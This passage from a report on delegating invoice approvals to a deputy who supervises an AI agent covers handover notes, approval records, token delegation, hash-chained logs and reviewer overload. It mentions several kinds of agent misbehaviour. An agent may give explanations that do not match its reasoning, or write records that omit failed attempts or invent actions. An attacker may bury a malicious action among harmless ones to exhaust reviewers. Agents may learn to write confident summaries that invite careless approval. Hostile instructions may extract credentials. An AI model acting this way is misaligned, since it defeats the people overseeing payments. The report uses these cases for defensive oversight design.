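The locums' patients were younger and had fewer illnesses. Grigoroglou and colleagues adjusted for this, but the remaining differences could still reflect why a patient saw a locum that day. Another possible explanation is that a doctor who will not see the patient again prefers to prescribe something rather than order a test and leave the case open. The deputy has a similar incentive to approve an invoice, because if she asks the supplier a question, she has to come back to it. After the owner's leave, the company should therefore compare how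 often the deputy and the owner each queried invoices, as well as how often they refused them.

A newcomer also needs time to learn the cases. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, a study of 95,282 patients, found that patients stayed in hospital 0.2 days longer if their junior doctor changed, and were less likely to go home on the day of the change. The delay is small, but in accounts payable it would be sensible not to start a grant on the morning of a payment run.

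### Reviewers who know the code

Many software teams require a colleague to review a programmer's change before they accept it. Code review is closer to an approval gate than patient care is, but researchers usually measure whether reviewers' comments were useful rather than how many faults they missed.

In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018), reviewers with the most experience of a file wrote 286 comments about it, of which 160 (56%) were useful. General reviewing experience made no significant difference. If the same is true of invoices, a deputy who has handled these suppliers before will be a better substitute than an accountant who has spent 20 years approving other things.

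Other results conflict with this. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites a Microsoft study in which experience with the file helped, but also a study in which general coding experience mattered most and familiarity with the file was not significantly associated with usefulness. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) also describes the evidence on experience as conflicting.

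Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "useful". According to *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023), programmers differ on what makes a comment useful, and some count praise, which may well improve a team's work but would not stop a fraudulent payment.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) finds that reviewers are often confused because they don't know the code or because nobody has explained the reason for the change. Before leaving, the owner can write down the reasons for a change, though the deputy will still lack the owner's years of familiarity with the code.

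### What a newcomer may notice

Suppose a supplier has charged 900 euros a month for years to maintain a machine that the company sold last spring. The order is still open and the supplier still files a service report, so the agent matches the invoice to both. The owner has approved the invoice so often that he has become habituated and no longer reads it. The deputy asks where the machine is because he is seeing the invoice for the first time.

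Some hospital evidence supports the idea that a fresh reviewer helps. *Nighttime Cross-Coverage is Associated with Decreased ICU Mortality* (Amaral, Barros and colleagues, 2014) examined 629 admissions to intensive care at one academic hospital. Each day of exposure to a covering doctor was associated with 23% lower odds of death. Covering doctors also made more decisions at night, and the paper suggests that their "second look" may have corrected their colleagues' mistakes.

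The result is fragile because the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.99, barely excluding no effect, and the study took place at a single hospital. Covering doctors gave more painkillers and more blood, but Amaral and colleagues did not show that these treatments saved lives. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* describes an earlier emergency-department study in which the only factor that reduced the risk of harm was the involvement of more than one doctor, including through a handover. This could mean that the benefit comes from a second opinion rather than the change of doctor, since a handover may give the patient both.

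*Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* cites research by Cohen in which programmers who reviewed their own code found only about half the defects an outsider would have found. The owner wrote the standing rules and may have set up many of the suppliers, so the deputy is more likely than he is to see a flaw in those. She should write down her doubts for him. The finding does not mean that he misses half the bad invoices, because he did not write the agent's proposals.

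A substitute can help a bank uncover fraud. American bank supervisors have long recommended that employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away from work each year, because some frauds need the perpetrator's constant attention and may be discovered when somebody else does the job. A head of accounts payable who logs in during his leave to approve a few invoices would defeat this purpose, even if he is conscientious.

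The owner and the deputy will probably miss different things. A handover note can tell the deputy what only the owner knows, but it can also make her review less independent. If he writes "Keller is always fine", she has less reason to check Keller's invoices. It is better to write that Keller normally sends two invoices a month of about 2,000 euros and let her decide what to do if a third arrives.

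### Do structured handovers prevent mistakes?

The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, a programme for hospital doctors. Its name is a mnemonic for what to cover. *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* lists the items as the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a to-do list, what might happen and how to respond, and a synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the doctor taking over repeats the main points in her own words.

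*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports results from nine hospitals that introduced the I-PASS handoff program for junior doctors. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

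The study compared each hospital before and after the change and had no control hospitals, so something else might have reduced errors. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained their doctors, observed handovers and ran a campaign to keep the programme going, so a form alone would probably not give a company the same benefit.

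Replications have been less encouraging. In Argentina, an uncontrolled before-and-after study, *Improved handoff quality and reduction in adverse events*, reported less harm after a children's hospital adopted I-PASS. A stronger trial, *Implementation of a Programme to Improve Handovers and Reduce Adverse Events in Argentina's Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2021), introduced the programme to different units at different times. Doctors covered more of the required points, but the rate of preventable harmful events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient days. The risk ratio was 1.0, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a 30% reduction.

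*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) also found better handovers without a significant change in patients' outcomes. Eight of nine elements of the written handovers had improved 18 months later. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that the programme's lasting value for experienced doctors needs more study, which matters here because the deputy is not a trainee.

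There is good evidence that structured handovers make people pass on more information, but the evidence on whether this prevents harm is mixed. A handover note is still worth an hour of the owner's time, though it does not justify giving the deputy a higher limit or letting them approve bank changes.

### A handover note for accounts payable

The I-PASS headings need some changes for an approval queue. The patient summary becomes the workflow's purpose and normal range, which the deputy needs in order to recognise an unusual request. The to-do list becomes the open cases, with the reason for each. The plans for what might happen become the reserved decisions and the people to call. The owner should also add the agent's known errors, which I-PASS has no heading for, so the deputy knows where to look if she has only two minutes.

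His note might read:

| Heading | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We pay suppliers the right amount, once, and on time. If in doubt, pay late, unless the supplier is on the attached list of those who would stop a delivery. |
| Normal range | Expect about 60 requests a day. Most invoices are between €300 and €6,000. I refuse or query three or four a week. The payment run must reach the bank by 15:00 on Thursday. |
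| Known errors of the agent | It sometimes treats a part delivery as complete, so compare the quantities. It misses a duplicate if the supplier has changed the invoice number, so search by amount too. |
| Open cases | Brandt: I am withholding €12,000 because the machine they delivered is faulty. Refuse the invoice until our engineer confirms the repair. Keller: one invoice is overdue because we lost the delivery note. Logistics is looking for a copy. Keller has not told me of any new bank account. |
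| Reserved decisions | Leave me all changes of bank details, wider permissions for the agent and deletions of supplier records. If a supplier needs money in a new account before I return, phone the number on file. The grant lets you approve one payment of up to €4,000. |
| Whom to call | The controller, for anything above €25,000 or three times the supplier's usual amount. The alternate, if you are ill or have a conflict of interest. The bank's fraud desk, to recall a payment. If the agent behaves strangely, stop it first and then call IT security. I will not send approvals by email or telephone. |

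The note should give the reason for an instruction wherever the deputy may have to apply it to a new case. If Brandt sends a second invoice for spare parts, a deputy who knows that the dispute is about the machine can ask whether the parts belong to the repair, whereas one told only "Do not pay Brandt" would not know whether the instruction applies.

Before he leaves, the owner should ask the substitute to explain the open cases back to him, as in the I-PASS handoff method. They could also spend a day deciding the same 60 requests separately and compare their answers. One day is too short to show who catches more fraud, but if she approves an invoice he refused, he has probably left something out of the handoff note.

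## What evidence should be captured automatically?

In September, an auditor picks out an invoice for 4,180 euros that the deputy approved during the owner's leave in July. The accounting system holds one line about it: "Approved 8 July, 10:42", followed by her name. She decided several hundred requests that fortnight and doesn't remember this one. The auditor wants to know:

- who made the decision;
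- whose authority she used, and whether it covered this invoice;
- what was on her screen;
- what the agent proposed, and on what basis;
- what happened afterwards.

The line answers only the first question, and only if nobody borrowed her login. The software has to record the rest as it happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. By September, the supplier's file may have changed and the software vendor may have replaced the model behind the agent.

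### Why a sign-off proves so little

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its 2013 staff guidance, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review worked. The warning concerns managers who compare financial figures with their expectations, but the same problem arises when someone compares an invoice with an order.

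The PCAOB wants auditors to repeat a sample of reviews. In its example, the financial controller of each of a company's four branches compares the month's expenses with the forecast and last year's figures, investigates large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor obtains the figures a controller used, repeats the comparison and checks for the same differences. The auditor also considers whether the controllers are competent and whether their threshold for investigating differences is low enough to catch a serious error.

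The staff wrote this guidance after finding many weak audits. In 46 of 309 audits covered by one inspection report, the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. In 39 of those, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. These figures cover several kinds of failure, so they don't measure how often an auditor simply accepted a signature.

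To repeat the deputy's check, the auditor needs the invoice, the order and the delivery note as they were on 8 July. If the deputy's screen displayed "Matched to order and delivery note", the auditor also has to test the matching, because the PCAOB expects evidence that system-generated information used in a review is complete and accurate. A lack of complaints about payments isn't enough evidence that the deputy checked them, because all the invoices in the sample may have been genuine, and a deputy who read nothing would then have had the same results.

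### What the approval record needs

The software should take the deputy's name from her own login. It should record the identifier of the delegation grant and the result of checking the grant when she approved, as evidence of her authority. It should also keep each version of the grant, because a link is not enough if somebody can edit the grant later.

The record needs a snapshot of the request as the approver saw it. Suppose she approves an invoice on a phone, where the layout leaves out the supplier's account number. An investigator who later opens the request on a desktop will see the number and wonder how she missed it. The software should therefore store the values it displayed, any warnings, the screen version, and whether she used a phone or a computer. It should also keep the documents she could open, or permanent references to their exact versions.

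The software should record the action the agent proposed, the data it used, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the company's rules. Recording versions helps the company find related mistakes. For example, if the agent starts treating part deliveries as complete after an update on 7 July, the company can search for every approval based on that version. The software should also record the agent's written explanation, because it may have influenced the deputy. But a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, so an investigator shouldn't treat the explanation as proof of why the agent proposed the action.

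The company needs separate time stamps for when the agent made the proposal, when the deputy opened it, when she decided and when the payment went out. It also needs a record of how long her queue was at the time and any complaint she had made about it, to judge whether she had a realistic chance of catching a problem.

The software can automatically record which checks the deputy ran, but only she can supply her reason for approving a request. If the software asks for a reason on all 60 daily requests, she will probably type "ok" for most of them. It would be more useful to ask only when she approves something despite a warning, and to let her add a note whenever she likes.

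The company should record refusals, requests that expired without review, and attempts that the software blocked. If someone tried three times to approve a bank change outside the grant, a list of successful approvals would not show those attempts.

The agent should not write these records itself, because its account might omit a failed attempt or describe an action that never took place. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that every participant generate its own audit records. In accounts payable, the approval application would record the decision and the payment software would record the release, with a shared request number connecting the two entries. If the approval application cannot save its entry, the payment should wait.

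### A complete record for one invoice

Suppose the owner's leave runs from 6 to 17 July 2026. For the auditor's 4,180-euro invoice, from a supplier called Huber, a full record might look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Approver | The deputy, by name and staff number |
| | Login | Her own password and a code from her phone |
| Under whose authority? | Owner | Head of accounts payable |
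| | Grant | Number 31, version 1, created by the owner on 26 June |
| | Result of the check at 10:42:07 | Valid; invoice for the German business; below €25,000; she neither requested nor prepared the payment |
| What did the agent propose? | Action | Approve Huber's invoice 7731 for €4,180, to be paid in the run of 9 July |
| | Who instructed the agent | Nobody individually; it processes every incoming invoice under an instruction the owner set up in March |
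| | Basis | 40 bearings ordered, 40 delivered; no earlier payment found |
| | Versions | Model of 7 May, agent instructions 14, payment rules 3.2 |
| | Why it needed approval | Above the €500 limit for payment under a standing rule |
| What did she see? | Screen | Version 8, desktop layout, no warnings |
| | Displayed values | Supplier, amount, quantities, account ending in 4419, due date |
| | Documents opened | Order and delivery note, stored in the versions she saw |
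| | Other checks | Search for invoices of the same amount; no result |
| | Requests waiting | 23; no complaint about the workload that week |
| What did she decide, and when? | Times, all UTC+2 | Proposed 09:15:30, opened 10:40:12, decided 10:42:07 |
| | Decision and its meaning | Approved; authorises payment but does not certify the quality of the goods |
| | Reason | "Quantities match. No other invoice for this amount." |
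| What happened next? | Check before release, 9 July, 11:30 | Amount and account unchanged; no credit note or earlier payment; approval still valid |
| | Payment | Accepted by the bank on 9 July at 13:05 |
| | Later events | None by 20 July |

The software fills in all of this except the quoted reason. It adds the later events as new entries with the same request number and leaves the entry from 8 July unchanged.

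Suppose the auditor discovers that the company had already paid for these bearings in June, under another invoice number. If the record didn't include the deputy's search, she would appear to have ignored the owner's advice to look for duplicates by amount. With the search recorded, the auditor can see that she looked and can run the same search again. The auditor may find that it covers only the current month, in which case the company has to fix the search and check every invoice that relied on it, whoever approved them.

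The record shows that she opened the delivery note, but does not prove that she read it. The 115 seconds she had the request open may include a telephone call. Interpreting such times is a separate problem from recording them.

### Rules on signatures and logs

American rules for medicines contain some of the clearest requirements for electronic approvals. They are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), and apply to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. They do not govern a manufacturer's ordinary invoices, but their main requirements transfer easily:

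- A signed record must give the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.
- The signature must stay linked to its record, so that nobody can use ordinary means to copy it onto another one.
- The system must automatically record when people create, change or delete records, and a change must not hide the earlier information.
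- A signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may reuse it.

Requiring signers to state what their signature means prevents a common misunderstanding about what they accepted responsibility for. Without that statement, a warehouse manager might sign Huber's invoice only to confirm that 40 bearings arrived, while the accounts department takes the signature as permission to pay.

Part 11 would also forbid the owner from giving the deputy his password. A non-biometric signature needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and the company must ensure that using someone else's signature takes two or more people working together. This protects the owner against one dishonest colleague, but he could still give the deputy both components. The company therefore also needs the written policies Part 11 requires, which hold people responsible for actions taken under their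 signatures.

When someone signs several times in one continuous session, Part 11 requires all the signature components for the first signature and at least one for each later signature. The deputy could therefore log in fully at nine and enter only her password for each later approval. The resulting record is good evidence of who approved the 40th invoice, but it doesn't show whether she examined it.

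According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the FDA announced that it would not, for the time being, enforce Part 11's rules on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying for active systems. Part 11 and the underlying rules on making medicines remained in effect, so companies still had to keep any records the underlying rules required.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Like the Act's oversight rules, this requirement starts in December 2027 at the earliest (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It would not normally cover an agent that pays invoices.

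*Record-keeping*, a guide to the logging duty, points out that the Act leaves the exact contents of the log open for most high-risk systems. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require a hiring system's log to name the person who accepted a recommendation, so a company's log could comply and still omit who approved a rejection and what that person saw.

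Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. For many approvals, six months would be too short. Germany, for example, generally requires companies to keep invoices for eight years. If the company deletes the approval record after six months, an auditor in the second year will have the invoice but no evidence of who examined it.

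### Two names in one access token

An approval record can be only as accurate as the identity information the software receives. When the deputy approves an invoice, the approval application usually has to contact the accounting system. It shows that it is allowed to do so with an access token, a short piece of data that a login service issues. If the token contains only the owner's name, the accounting system will record that the owner approved the invoice.

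RFC 8693, the internet standard that separates delegation from impersonation, provides a way to include both people. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a field called "act", for actor, to accompany the existing field "sub", for subject. For the deputy's work during the owner's leave, the fields would be:

| Field | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| sub: whose authority the token uses | Owner | Owner |
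| act: who is acting | Deputy | Missing |

With delegation, the accounting system can record that the deputy acted on the owner's authority. Impersonation leaves a record of her involvement in the login service at most, and an investigator would have to find that record and match its time to the entry in the accounting system.

To obtain a delegation token, the approval application sends the login service two tokens, one representing the owner and one representing the deputy. The owner's token can contain a "may_act" field naming the deputy as someone who may act for the owner. The login service checks both tokens and, if everything is in order, issues a new one with both names, a limited scope and an expiry time. If the application sends only the owner's token, the result can't be delegation, because nothing identifies the deputy.

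An owner who is away is not logged in, so the company has to decide where his token comes from. The standard leaves such questions of trust to each organisation. One solution is for the login service to check the stored grant and then issue a token in his name. The authority then comes from the grant, and the company doesn't have to keep his password or an old login session active for two weeks.

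The company also needs to take care when withdrawing the deputy's authority, because a token exchange under RFC 8693 happens once and does not tie the new token closely to the old ones. If the finance director ends the grant at 14:00, a token issued at 13:55 may keep working until it expires. The standard's examples include a token that lasts 60 seconds and one that lasts an hour. For payments, the company should use short-lived tokens and check the grant again at each approval.

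When authority is delegated more than once, one "act" field can contain another. If the deputy tells the agent to fetch a bank statement on the owner's behalf, the token would name the owner as the subject and the agent as the current actor, with the deputy nested inside as the previous actor. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to decide on access from the subject and the current actor alone, though it may record previous actors.

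When a deputy instructs an agent, the agent's token lists the deputy only as a previous actor, so the token alone cannot enforce separation of duties. The approval application must keep its own record of who gave the instruction.

The token also doesn't replace the approval record. Its scope might allow her to approve invoices, but it doesn't identify Huber's invoice or show what was on her screen. The token expires soon after she uses it, so the software has to copy both names into the record.

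### Extending the standard to AI agents

Several people have proposed ways to extend this to AI agents. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless somebody renews or replaces them. None of the proposals discussed here is a finished standard.

The most advanced proposal appears to be *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). It requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. If an agent acts for a user, the audit trail should preserve the link to that user. The draft advises against fixed API keys (long-lived codes that programs use to access other software), partly because such a key does not identify who is using it. If three agents in accounts payable shared a key, the log could not show which of them proposed a payment. By September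 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the IETF's page on the draft.

The IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a related draft, lists the minimum that Kasselman and colleagues want in an audit record: the agent's identifier and security state, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time, and any later withdrawal of the agent's permission. They define no format for this record, so the draft proposes a signed record called a Permit.

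This list covers whether an agent had permission to act. It would help the auditor in accounts payable, but it omits what the deputy saw, why she approved the invoice, and whether the bank made the payment. The company would still need most of the fields in Huber's record to judge whether a person had reviewed the action properly.

Under RFC 8693, the name in the "act" field could belong to a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, and other systems have no standard way to tell which. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a field for the type of actor, with "ai_agent" as a possible value. It also requires a field that identifies who assigned the actor's name, because two companies that exchange requests may each have an agent called "invoices-1". If the type is missing, systems that treat people and agents differently should apply their stricter rules for unknown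 actors.

McGuinness's draft does not specify who may act for whom, so a token could correctly identify the agent and the deputy even if company policy forbids the arrangement. According to the draft, the service issuing a new token has not necessarily verified the earlier actors in it, so an investigator should look for confirmation in the earlier systems' own logs. The draft will expire on 1 November 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it.

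*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) addresses the problem of unverified earlier actors. It notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so that differ in how much of the chain they disclose. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines delegation through several agents with evidence that a user consented. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses existing mechanisms to narrow an agent's authority, without defining new token fields.

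The proposed standards overlap, and a company that builds its software around one may have to change it later. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), an earlier proposal for agents acting on behalf of users, expired in February 2026. The company can protect itself by keeping plain fields in its own record for the owner, the deputy, the agent and whoever instructed the agent. It can then translate tokens from whichever standard prevails into those fields.

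### How chained hashes reveal changes

An administrator with access to the log could change a record after a fraud, but a hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the data produces a very different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

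In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

**h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)**

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The first record uses an agreed starting value.

Suppose the log contains these entries:

| i | Record r_i | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 4101 | Deputy approves Huber, €4,180 | H(h_4100 ‖ r_4101) |
| 4102 | Deputy refuses Brandt, €12,000 | H(h_4101 ‖ r_4102) |
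| 4103 | Deputy approves Keller, €2,050 | H(h_4102 ‖ r_4103) |

If an administrator changes "refuses" to "approves" in record 4102, the hash an auditor calculates from that record no longer matches the stored h_4102. If the administrator also replaces h_4102, h_4103 no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h_4102. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the log causes a similar mismatch.

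However, an administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash from record 4102 onwards. A computer does this for thousands of records in less than a second, and the new chain will be consistent. The administrator can also delete the last 20 records, and the remaining chain will still pass every check.

The company therefore needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere he cannot change it. The software could send it to the external auditor every evening, along with the number of records. Suppose Wednesday's message contains h_4160. If he later changes record 4102 and recalculates the chain, he will get a different h_4160. If he deletes the records after 4140, the auditor will see that 20 are missing. A hash reveals almost nothing about the invoices, so the company can share it without sharing the log. The IETF's draft on auditing also lists independent third-party logging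 as an option.

Records made since the hash was last copied outside the system can still be changed without detection. If the software sends the hash at 18:00, someone could alter a record from that morning at 15:00 and recalculate the chain before the hash goes out. Sending a hash every ten minutes would shorten this period, and the software could also send one immediately after an emergency payment.

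A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the deputy used the owner's password, the chain will preserve her decision under his name. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find missing approvals, the company should regularly compare the log with the bank's list of payments, which comes from outside the company's systems. Every payment should match either a person's approval or a standing rule that allowed it.

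### The cost of recording too much

Recording everything, including the deputy's keystrokes and a video of her screen, would greatly reduce her privacy and add little evidence, though a company may be tempted to do it because storage is cheap. The auditor needs to know which documents she opened but doesn't need a record of her mouse movements.

Some of the useful fields also reveal how she works. From two weeks of opening and decision times, her manager could work out when she took breaks and how fast she was each day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In Germany, a works council has a say when a company introduces software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers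 and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work.

The company should tell the deputy what it records and why. It should also restrict access to detailed timings to people investigating a particular payment or testing whether reviews work. If managers used the timings to rank employees, she would have a reason to leave each invoice open longer without reading it, which would make the timings less reliable as evidence.

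Snapshots may contain other people's information. An invoice from the company doctor might name an employee, and a payment run might include bonuses. If the log collects all of this in one place, it can become a more attractive target than the accounting system. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the minimum necessary data in tokens, and the same principle would work for the log. Huber's record, for instance, contains the last four digits of the account and can include a reference to the supplier file, where anyone with permission to open it can find the rest.

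The log should never contain passwords or access tokens, because anyone who can read it might use them. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, since a hostile instruction could cause it to disclose them. That rule also makes credentials less likely to end up in a stored conversation.

Too much detail makes a log harder to read. If the agent produced 200 technical events per request and handled 60 requests a day, it would generate 120,000 events over the ten working days of the owner's two-week leave. One of them might be a blocked attempt to change a supplier's bank details, which nobody would find in time by browsing. The approval record should be short enough to read in a minute or two, with a link to the technical log, and blocked attempts should also go straight to a named person.

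Different evidence can have different retention periods. These are possible settings for the example:

| Evidence | Who can open it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval record, snapshot and grant | Finance managers and auditors | As long as the invoice |
| Opening times, documents opened and queue length | Auditors, and investigators with a named case | Until the annual audit is complete |
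| Agent's technical log | IT security and investigators | 12 months |

Six months would be too soon to delete the timings, because an audit of July's payments might not begin until the following January. Keeping them for eight years would be hard to justify. If an investigation starts, the company should suspend deletion of the relevant records.

Deletion can conflict with a hash chain, since removing data from a record changes its hash. One solution is to store the personal data outside the chain and put in the record only a hash of the data combined with a long random number. The company can later delete both the data and the number without breaking the chain. Without the random number, someone could try every plausible review time or account number until the hash matched. Even after deleting both, the company should get legal advice before treating the remaining hash as anonymous.

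## How can an organisation keep approval from becoming a formality?

Suppose the deputy has 40 approval requests a day of her own and takes on the owner's 60. If a proper check takes three minutes, she needs five hours a day for all 100. If the rest of her job leaves her only two and a half hours, she has 90 seconds per request, which is half the time she needs, and training won't make up the difference.

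The company should do this calculation before the owner leaves. If standing rules settle 20 of the owner's requests and a colleague takes over 30 of the delegate's own, she has 50 left, which she can review in two and a half hours. The grant can then set her daily maximum at 50 and send any further requests to the alternate. Without a maximum, the company may not notice that she is overloaded, because she can still clear her queue every day by rushing.

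### A simulation in which more review is less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets more requests than she can handle. The simulation uses 125 actions by a coding agent, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

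The reviewer's reliability r is the probability that she stops a dangerous action. It depends on her capacity C and on ℓ, the number of reviews she has done:

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

With C = 25, she stops every dangerous action up to her 25th review. Reliability then falls by 0.02 per review, to 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays. Turan tried different cut-off scores to find the share of actions that she should review:

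| Capacity C | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer with C = 25 sees all 125 actions, she reviews about the last 60 at her lowest reliability and misses four out of five dangerous actions among them. If she sees only 64% of the actions, she reviews 80, and only about 15 come that late. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but she catches a larger share of the ones she sees. This helps only if the risk scores are used to choose which actions skip review. Skipping actions at random would not help, because even at her lowest reliability she stops one dangerous action in five.

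Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people. If the modelled reviewer deteriorates so steeply, it is no surprise that sending her less works better in the model. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Turan acknowledges, and the field evidence on decision fatigue is weak. The 64% therefore can't serve as a target for accounts payable. Turan also excludes problems such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and a company can measure whether the person or the software judges better. The deputy's lack of time is a firmer reason to send her fewer requests.

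The same simulation covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When 88% of the harmless actions went to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When only 26% went to her, the attack failed until there were about 100. A fraudster could send the deputy dozens of small, correct invoices before a forged one. The approval software should detect a sudden rise in requests from one supplier and hold them as a group for closer review.

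### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Turan's model covers a single stretch of work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over longer periods, overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. Someone who only approves an agent's work no longer looks for evidence or solves the problems herself, so she gradually loses her skill and her sense of what is going on.

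Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent may change too if developers train it to treat approvals as a sign of success. It would then learn from a tired reviewer's approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely.

Their paper is a position paper and includes no tests of its own. It draws on research into older automated systems, early studies of people using chatbots, and programmers' accounts of how dull the work has become. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't show how fast accountants lose it. Two weeks is probably too short for the deputy's skills to suffer. The owner is at more risk if he has approved matches for three years without matching an invoice himself.

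Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as asking for fewer and better-chosen approvals, making the reviewer commit to a view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors, re-examining past decisions, rotating staff and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They recommend combining several. The evidence for these remedies varies widely.

### Fewer requests and clearer screens

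Sending people fewer requests saves time, but it may not make them more careful with the rest. In Yan's experiment, people who received only the prompts that an AI model passed on were no stricter than those who decided all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts is a light load, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at 100 a day. Still, it suggests that a company should check how reviewers use the time they gain.

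An organisation can reduce the number of approvals by grouping related requests. If Huber sends five invoices for one order, the deputy can check them together against the order and may notice that they add up to more than the company agreed to pay. This differs from a "select all" button, which groups requests only because they are in the same queue.

A clearer screen might state the consequence and the missing check, replacing "Update supplier record?" with "Send all future payments to Keller, about 400,000 euros a year, to a new account. Nobody has telephoned Keller to confirm it." Research on hospital checklists supports being this specific. Adding an explicit instruction to check the patient's identification raised the detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. An instruction like this helps with the error it names. Approvers would soon get as used to a screen with 15 such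 instructions as they were to the old one, so the company has to know which errors matter most.

### Judging first, and doing some of the work by hand

The software could show the deputy the documents and ask whether she would pay before it reveals the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't sway her.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. One asked people to decide before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. People least liked the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Deciding first does not fully prevent over-reliance, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did so and still sometimes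 abandoned a correct judgement.

A deputy who approves invoices while the owner is away doesn't have time to judge every one twice. The company could require a second judgement only for payments above 10,000 euros and for a few random smaller ones, so that she stays used to forming her own view.

An aviation experiment supports returning some of the work to people. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulator. At first they missed many of its failures. After they did the task by hand for ten minutes, they noticed significantly more once the automation resumed. This suggests that the owner and deputy should each match a few invoices a day without the agent. An unrelated task wouldn't give them the same practice, though it might relieve boredom.

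Rotation also means that every newcomer has to learn the cases, a drawback clear from the hospital studies of substitutes. If the approver changed every day, each one would look at the requests afresh, but none would know that Keller normally sends two invoices a month.

### Does a second approver help?

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. In an independent check, each nurse separately works out whether the patient, drug and dose are right. In a primed check, the first nurse shares her answer and the second confirms it.

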